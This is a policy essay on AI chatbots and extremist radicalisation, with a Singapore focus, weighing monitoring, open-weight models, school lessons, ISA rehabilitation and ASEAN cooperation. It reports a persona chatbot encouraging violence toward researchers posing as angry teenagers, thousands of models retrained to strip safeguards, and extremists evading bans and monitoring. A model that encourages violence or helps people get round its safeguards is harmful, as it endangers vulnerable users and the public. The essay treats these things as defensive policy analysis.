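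Every system's answers rejected both jihadism and the deliberate killing of civilians. On Islamism, the general systems' answers described a contested school of thought and included warnings about authoritarianism. Among the Islamic systems, Usul's answer described an Islamic state as a religious obligation but stated that violence was not needed to establish it. Answers from two others gave religion a role in public life without requiring a particular form of state, and those from the remaining two were neutral. The Qutb persona on Character.AI gave the fullest defence of Islamism, while the platform's ordinary mode did not defend it, so the choice of persona changed the answer.

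Hassan concludes that AI systems do not currently appear to lead users directly to jihadism. His results support this for a curious user who asks one plain question. He describes the answers as a snapshot, and he asked only in English and without follow-ups, so he can't say how the systems would have answered in Malay or Arabic. Testing only with plain questions can also miss risks, because a filter that works well on famous names and doctrines can still miss a user with a grievance. Character.AI, for example, blocked Hassan's attempts to create personas of Osama bin Laden and two other jihadist leaders, but it encouraged violence when researchers posed as angry teenagers.

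His main recommendation is close to the commentary's theory. He wants AI systems to present several interpretations so that no single ideology dominates a user's understanding. Haziq Jani and his co-authors could have asked for this design, since it targets epistemic closure directly. But it would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide which interpretations to include, and a religious service such as Usul could reasonably reply that its users chose it for its point of view.

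### Monitoring, referral and sharing

After releasing a model, a developer can look for patterns across conversations that no single refusal would reveal. The developer must decide how long to keep chats, which signals prompt a human review, and whether to ban a suspicious user or keep watching. This monitoring reduces the privacy of people who confide in chatbots about their health or marriages. As with platform classifiers, most flags will be false if real plotters are rare. The clearest sign of failure is banned users returning under new names, and Boko Haram's units apparently treated bans as a routine nuisance.

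Monitoring worries some extremists. Broekaert and Clarke quote an IS supporter who recommended chatbots that run on a user's own computer because companies might report users' questions to the authorities. So monitoring probably deters some people and pushes others towards tools that nobody monitors.

A company that finds a threat must decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's chats before the 2026 mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but Broekaert and Clarke say the company failed to act on them appropriately. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* says OpenAI did not contact local police despite recommendations from its safety team. The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was at the time.

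If companies reported every violent fantasy, police would spend much of their time on novelists and unhappy teenagers, and people who need help might stop talking to chatbots. Reports could do more harm in Singapore, where they could contribute to detention without trial under the ISA. A sensible rule would require a specific target, preparation or date before a company calls the police, and would leave the decision to a trained person. In April 2026, the start-up Throughline announced that it would offer human and chatbot support to OpenAI's users who showed signs of radicalisation. Such support could handle less urgent cases and let police concentrate on plots, though a committed extremist can ignore it.

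Companies can also warn each other, since a group that loses its accounts with one company can otherwise continue with another. Former Boko Haram members named six different tools. Sharing the methods people use to evade safeguards seems a better place to start than sharing details of suspicious accounts, because every company could test its own model against those methods without learning who the users were. Account details reveal much more about people, and a mistaken flag could follow an innocent person from one service to the next.

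### When anyone can download the model

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the company running the model itself. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run and alter it. This benefits research and access. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers can't recall a published model, and that users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer also doesn't see users' conversations, and has no accounts to suspend or activity to report.

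Modified models are easy to find. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly retrained to lack safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's first benchmark, open models without their safeguards complied with almost every request. These models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but Broekaert and Clarke argue that this hardly matters to terrorists, whose tasks are often simple.

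The developer's main remaining option is to act before publishing the model, by testing a version deliberately stripped of its safeguards and by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper reports that carefully selecting training data makes a model about ten times harder to tamper with, though limited retraining still defeats this protection. Data selection also does little about persuasion, because a model that can write a sermon or a campaign speech can write propaganda. Hosting sites could refuse models advertised as uncensored, but copies would survive elsewhere.

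### Three sets of proposals

Yeo fears that AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks online, will find vulnerable people, approach them under invented identities and draw them into private extremist groups. To prevent this, he wants the law to ban AI agents from making unsolicited contact with humans, even for harmless purposes, and from running synthetic personas on the open web. He also wants platforms to tie accounts to real people, and developers to stop agents from opening social media accounts, sending unsolicited messages or impersonating humans.

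The plan's strength is that it doesn't rely on developers alone. An extremist with a downloaded model can ignore its maker's rules but still needs an account on a platform young people use. The plan also has considerable drawbacks, because a complete ban would stop a charity's agent from offering help to someone in distress, and tying accounts to people would endanger dissidents who need anonymity. Yeo acknowledges that there is no current evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. A narrower rule that required agents to identify themselves and banned false personas would protect people almost as well.

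In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) base their proposals on how extremists already use AI. They want developers to test models against particular kinds of extremist and publish the results in transparency reports and system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. They also want AI companies, social media platforms and outside researchers to share warning signs. GIFCT began a group for its own members in early 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum already brings leading AI developers together, though not specifically on terrorism.

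VOX-Pol's first article in the same series (2026) supports the case for separate tests. Salafi-jihadist images often avoid gore and human faces and instead use lions or horses that followers recognise from IS propaganda. Extreme right-wing users make jokes, such as showing the Christchurch attacker riding a child's pink bicycle. A test that looks for explicit slogans would miss both. Specialised tests will become outdated quickly as symbols change, and publishing too much detail about them could help extremists evade them. Companies could publish the scores but give the test questions only to auditors.

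The third set starts from a future disaster and works backwards. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He expects the model behind it to be either a closed model with poor safeguards or a model with public weights. Juelich co-wrote *A Pre-mortem*, so it is not independent support for her Nigerian findings.

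The paper covers downloaded models better than a list of duties for developers could, because it includes distributors and governments. But its threshold excludes most of the commentary's concerns. Neither Chail's intrusion nor the two Singaporean teenagers' plans would have met it. Yeo's ban would not have affected the teenagers either, because they approached the chatbots themselves. Czerwinsky and Macdonald's testing fits these cases best and is the most practical place to begin, since it requires neither a new kind of law nor an identity check for every user.

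### Voluntary frameworks and a binding law

Singapore could ask developers for such tests but has no general AI law that would require them. IMDA's 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI recommends safety testing, incident reporting and clear responsibility among the companies involved. In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, which advises organisations to limit what agents can do and keep humans accountable for them. This advice is close to Yeo's concern. Both frameworks are voluntary, while the Broadcasting Act and the Online Criminal Harms Act are binding but deal with content.

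ASEAN's guidance is not binding either. Its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics dates from 2024, and an expanded guide from 2025 covers generative AI. The guides helpfully give about ten governments with very different laws a common vocabulary. But ASEAN has no regulator that could inspect a model or fine its maker, so a developer that ignores the guides risks at most its reputation.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them (including by simulated attack), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Singaporeans may benefit indirectly if companies release the same tested model everywhere.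 But the duties concern large-scale risks, and they don't require a developer to tell the police about a 17-year-old who asks how to print a gun.

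## Schools, communities, rehabilitation and cooperation across borders

The commentary's other four recommendations concern pupils, congregations, detainees and officials in other countries. In Singapore, the people of most concern are now young. According to AsiaOne's *'Do not outsource your judgement to a machine'* (2026), the government's 2026 threat assessment recorded eight new ISA cases in a year, six of them involving people aged 20 or below. There were four youth cases between 2017 and 2021, and there have been 15 since 2022. Shanmugam (2026), in *Religious Rehabilitation Group Retreat*, said that the average time it takes to radicalise had fallen from two years to one over a decade, and that some people take only days.

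These numbers are alarming but small, which makes prevention hard to evaluate. Fifteen cases since 2022 is about three a year. If the underlying rate stayed at three, chance alone would produce one case or none in about one year out of five. New lessons introduced just before such a year could appear to work even if they had no effect.

### What lessons can do

Detecting AI manipulation is the least promising of the skills that Ali and colleagues want schools to teach. Singapore's police often need forensic work to identify AI-generated content, so a 13-year-old has little chance of doing it by eye. Pupils can more realistically learn to ask who posted a video, where it first appeared and what evidence would count against it.

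Singapore's schools already teach some of this. Desmond Lee, the education minister, said in July 2026 that Character and Citizenship Education includes material to help students recognise and reject harmful online content, including extremist ideologies. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of media doorstop by Mr K Shanmugam* (2026), schools also block harmful content on students' learning devices and work with the Internal Security Department to train teachers and counsellors to spot warning signs. Lee promised to strengthen the lessons but gave no evidence of what students learn from them.

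Controlled studies suggest that even brief teaching has some effect. Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, showed some participants a short list of tips for spotting false news. In a US sample of 4,907 people, 24% of those who saw the tips rated a false headline as accurate, compared with 32% of those who had not seen them. The tips widened the gap between people's ratings of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%, and some of this gain remained several weeks later. In a well-educated online sample in India, the gain was 17.5% and did not last. In a mostly rural Indian sample, the tips had no effect.

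"Prebunking" lessons warn people about a manipulative technique before they meet it. *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (Saleh and colleagues, 2021) tested a game that teaches players how extremists find, befriend and isolate recruits. In a randomised experiment with 291 people, players became better at spotting manipulative messages. But the test came straight after the game, and such effects can fade. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefit of a similar game about fake news lasted three months when players were retested regularly, but faded within two months when they were not.

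These studies are decent evidence that lessons with refreshers can improve judgement, but much weaker evidence that they prevent extremism, because none followed people to see whether they came to support violence. Rating a headline also takes seconds, whereas Chail talked to his chatbot for three weeks and wanted to believe it.

If epistemic closure makes people reject evidence, as the commentary argues, they will presumably reject the lesson too, or use it only against news they already dislike. One boy's case suggests how early this can happen. He saw a video of IS fighters in early 2023, when he was 12, and was a staunch supporter within about a year. He told relatives and a few schoolmates, and several of them tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of it, according to the Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Restriction Order under the Internal Security Act against Singaporean youth*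 (2026). An hour of citizenship class would have had to compete with the roughly nine hours a day he was spending on a pro-IS website.

The recommendation still holds because most pupils are open to evidence, but the difficulty means lessons should begin in primary school. They should also cover the material that draws pupils in. Writing alone for RSIS in June 2026, Ali asked for redesigned digital literacy programmes that show young people how violent online subcultures exploit their distress about foreign wars. This is more specific than anything on education in the commentary, and a teacher could build a lesson around it.

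To find out whether the lessons work, the education ministry could introduce them in some schools a year before others and test both groups months later, without warning, on true and false items. The lessons would have failed if the gain had vanished by then, or if pupils had become suspicious of everything. Guess and colleagues found a little of this suspicion, because their tips also lowered trust in mainstream headlines.

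### Open discussion and the duty to report

Singapore has plenty of institutions that could host the open discussions in the second recommendation. The RRG has run a helpline since 2015 and an app for chatting with counsellors since 2016, according to Hussin's *Strategic Counterterrorism, Terrorist Rehabilitation and Community Engagement*. In May 2026 it added a WhatsApp channel for religious reflections and commentary on current affairs. The helpline and app let people ask questions in private, but a channel mainly broadcasts answers, so it is further from the open inquiry the commentary calls for.

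The government's message to young people is close to the commentary's. On 17 November 2026 Zaqy Mohamad, the acting minister in charge of Muslim affairs, told a youth forum not to "outsource your judgement to a machine". His three steps, "Recognise, Reflect, Respond", are to ask who made a piece of content and why, to check its source and context before sharing it, and to respond with care. Responding with care includes not reposting extremist material, even to condemn it, because reposting can spread it further. AsiaOne also reported his advice to listen to a friend before judging, and to report support for violence immediately.

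Those last two pieces of advice conflict. A teenager who half-believes IS propaganda needs someone to argue with, but he will keep quiet if he thinks an honest answer could lead to detention. Shanmugam acknowledged that parents have the same fear, but said that a son who comes forward gets counselling and finishes school, while one who carries out an attack faces a very long detention or the death penalty. The ministry also says that early cases may need only counselling, with no arrest.

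Some evidence supports this. Thio (2022), in *Securitisation and Solidarity in Singapore after 9-11*, cites cases in which relatives of schoolboys taken in by IS propaganda went to the RRG themselves and got the boys counselling. In July 2026 the government announced that it had detained three boys aged 14, 15 and 19 who planned attacks in Singapore. All three had shared their views with people around them. Someone at the 14-year-old's school reported him weeks before he planned to stab teachers and classmates. Nobody reported the boy with the pro-IS website, although his family knew.

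These cases show that friends and relatives often see the signs first, but nobody seems to have made the comparison needed to show that open discussion prevents radicalisation. A host could at least reduce the conflict between open discussion and reporting by saying at the start that threats and plans will be reported to the authorities, but offensive opinions will not. In his June 2026 piece, Ali prefers sustained contact in schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods to large multicultural events. This seems right, because a boy is unlikely to discuss martyrdom at a large event.

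The share of cases in which worried families seek help before ISD finds out would be a better measure of success than attendance, since interfaith discussions mostly attract people who already like them. If that share stayed low while the number of events grew, the recommendation would be failing.

### From an ISA order to release

Rehabilitation has the longest record of the five recommendations, and in Singapore it starts with an order under the ISA. A detention order keeps the person in custody, while a restriction order lets him live at home but requires him to get official approval to travel, move house, change jobs or use the internet. Thio explains that the government can renew either order after an initial two years. It must tell a detainee the grounds for his detention, and he can make his case to an advisory board headed by a Supreme Court judge. If the board advises release, the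 government needs the President's agreement to keep holding him. Since 1989 the courts have been able to review only whether the government followed the procedure.

In detention, religious counsellors from the RRG challenge detainees' readings of ideas such as jihad, and psychologists work on personal causes such as an attraction to violence. A separate aftercare group supports their families with money and advice. Hussin, who co-wrote the commentary, described seven changes that ISD psychologists look for, which follow no fixed order. They include regret for what the detainees did, recognition of how they were drawn in, and a commitment not to return. The change closest to the commentary's theory is "cognitive restructuring", in which detainees learn to consider several sources and think less rigidly.

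Rehabilitation can take a lot of work. In December 2022, the Internal Security Department (ISD) detained a 15-year-old boy who supported al-Qaeda and IS and had considered attacking non-Muslims in Singapore. ISD blamed his reliance on foreign extremist preachers partly on poor critical thinking. Over three years he had two religious counsellors, two mentors, regular sessions with psychologists and weekly visits from his family. Tutors prepared him for national exams, in which he finished in the top fifth of his school cohort. ISD released him in December 2025 under a suspension direction, which carries conditions like those of a restriction order and lets the minister detain him again if he breaks them.

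If ISD's account of his change is right, the boy's case is the best available evidence that critical thinking may still be teachable after radicalisation has closed a person's mind. But it took a team of counsellors, mentors and tutors for one boy, and no school could offer that to every pupil. *The Singapore Model*, a 2020 article for the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the same problem for countries with more cases. It notes that the UK had hundreds of cases, while Singapore had detained around 100 people since 2001.

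### What the results show

Few people return to extremism after release. Between 2002 and April 2015, the authorities released 57 people, one of whom returned to extremism, according to RSIS's *57 Extremists Released From Detention Since 2002* (2015). About two years later, Hussin counted 83 people detained, 62 released and two who had returned. In 2020, RUSI also counted two, among roughly 100 people who had been through detention and counselling.

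The record with people who radicalised alone, the commentary's main concern, is shorter and less clear. RUSI put the RRG's success rate with the IS generation at nearer 25%, compared with an eventual release rate of about 90% for members of Jemaah Islamiyah, the South-East Asian network behind the 2002 Bali bombings. It suggested that religious scholars may have less influence over people who learned their religion online. Yet by April 2024 Singapore had released 23 of its 30 self-radicalised Singaporean detainees and let 14 of 18 restriction orders lapse, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Rehabilitation Efforts for Self-Radicalised Individuals* (2024). RUSI's figure and the ministry's cover different groups, since the ministry counts from 2007, but RUSI's low early rate may partly reflect that many of the IS generation had only recently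 been detained.

Release does not prove success, because the same authorities run the programme and decide who leaves. The low rate of return is more impressive, but it has other possible explanations. The authorities keep detaining the people they consider most dangerous, and they supervise many of the rest for years. RUSI adds that only a small fraction of convicted terrorists commit further terrorist offences anyway. Singapore understandably has no comparison group of similar people released without counselling, so the figures can't show how much of the result is due to the RRG.

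Newer cases may also need a different programme. In his June 2026 piece, Ali discussed a 19-year-old whose beliefs combined support for Hamas, a wish to bring about social collapse, and the ideas of incels, a misogynist online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of partners. Ali, who co-chairs the RRG, conceded that the group's work of correcting people's theology is no longer enough in such cases, and asked for religious counsellors to work closely with psychologists and social workers.

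### Can anyone tell whether a detainee means it?

A detainee who wants to go home has a reason to tell his counsellors what they want to hear. Thio writes that rehabilitation works only with voluntary cooperation, which is difficult to establish when the alternative is indefinite detention. Mohamed Feisal and Ahmad Saiful Rijal, both RRG counsellors, write in *Reintegrating Extremists in Southeast Asia* that some participants in Indonesia join deradicalisation programmes only to deceive the authorities.

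Singapore's history gives another reason for caution. In 1987 the government arrested 16 people under the ISA over an alleged Marxist conspiracy, and nine of them later withdrew their confessions, as Thio recounts. The detainees were very different from IS supporters and were treated more harshly, but the episode shows that a statement made in ISA custody isn't good evidence of what someone believes.

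The programme's defenders can reply that nobody is released on the basis of one interview. Counsellors and psychologists assess a detainee separately over months or years, and it is hard to pretend for that long in front of several people. After his release, the Internal Security Department (ISD) can judge him by his behaviour. *Update on cases under the Internal Security Act*, published by ISD, describes a woman under a restriction order who made no genuine effort to take part in rehabilitation and kept contacting IS supporters overseas, so ISD detained her. A fixed prison sentence has its own problem, since the prisoner leaves on a set date whatever he thinks.

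The reply is fairly convincing about public safety, because a man who pretends to have changed and then lives peacefully for twenty years poses no danger to his neighbours. It gives less support to the commentary's claim that such programmes change how people think. The woman's case was also easy, since she hardly pretended. And because supervision restricts internet access, the hardest test of a person's judgement may come only when the order lapses and he can talk freely to strangers and chatbots.

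A fairer test of the commentary's claim would compare how detainees weigh unfamiliar evidence before counselling, at release and some years after supervision ends. Researchers from outside the RRG and ISD should run it, and the results should not affect anyone's release, so that detainees have less reason to pretend they have changed. Feisal and Rijal report that practitioners in the region already want better ways to measure behavioural change.

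### Cooperation across borders

The fourth recommendation has the weakest example. Ali and colleagues offer Indonesia's cybersecurity partnership with the Netherlands as a model of "transnational epistemic resilience" but do not describe what it does. The two governments signed a letter of intent on cyber cooperation in 2018. Cybersecurity mainly means protecting networks and data from attack, not stopping a teenager from believing IS propaganda. The two can overlap, as when the 19-year-old whom Singapore detained in 2026 tried to attack the websites of Muslim organisations he considered deviant. But a partnership could deal with every such attack without changing his beliefs.

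ASEAN would have been a more natural choice. Its binding Convention on Counter Terrorism, signed in 2007 and in force since 2011, commits members to cooperate against terrorist financing and movement, exchange intelligence and share good practice on rehabilitation. ASEAN followed it with a plan of action against radicalisation and violent extremism in 2018 and a work plan in 2019, both running to 2025. These came before ChatGPT and address extremist use of the internet and social media, but not generative AI. ASEAN issued its voluntary AI guides later.

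ASEAN decides by consensus, so a single reluctant government can block or weaken a proposal. The convention also commits members to non-interference in each other's internal affairs. The European Union has a stronger arrangement, under which an authority in one member state can order a hosting company in another to remove terrorist content within an hour. ASEAN has no equivalent, and its members would have to trust each other's definition of terrorism before they accepted one. For example, Myanmar's military rulers declared the rival civilian government a terrorist organisation in 2021, and few of their neighbours would want to remove that government's posts at the military's request.

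National laws and programmes differ too. Singapore can detain someone who has committed no violence, while Indonesia's programme is for convicted terrorists. In the southern Philippines, local governments offer money and services to fighters who surrender. Intelligence that is enough for a detention order in Singapore may not be enough for a court elsewhere. Singapore also deports foreigners it considers radicalised, including 27 Bangladeshi workers in a 2016 case that Thio cites. Their rehabilitation then depends entirely on the country that receives them. An agreement between governments to hand over case notes and counselling plans would be modest but useful.

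Practitioners already cooperate on a smaller scale. Singapore hosted an East Asia Summit meeting on religious rehabilitation in 2015, and an Indonesian forensic psychologist spoke at the RRG's 2026 retreat. Such exchanges need no treaty, but they are too slow to deal with a new propaganda channel. To respond faster, each government could name one contact point and record how long it takes to answer requests. But cooperation between countries will achieve little if their agencies don't act on the information they receive, as Indonesia's failure to remove a known Telegram training channel showed.
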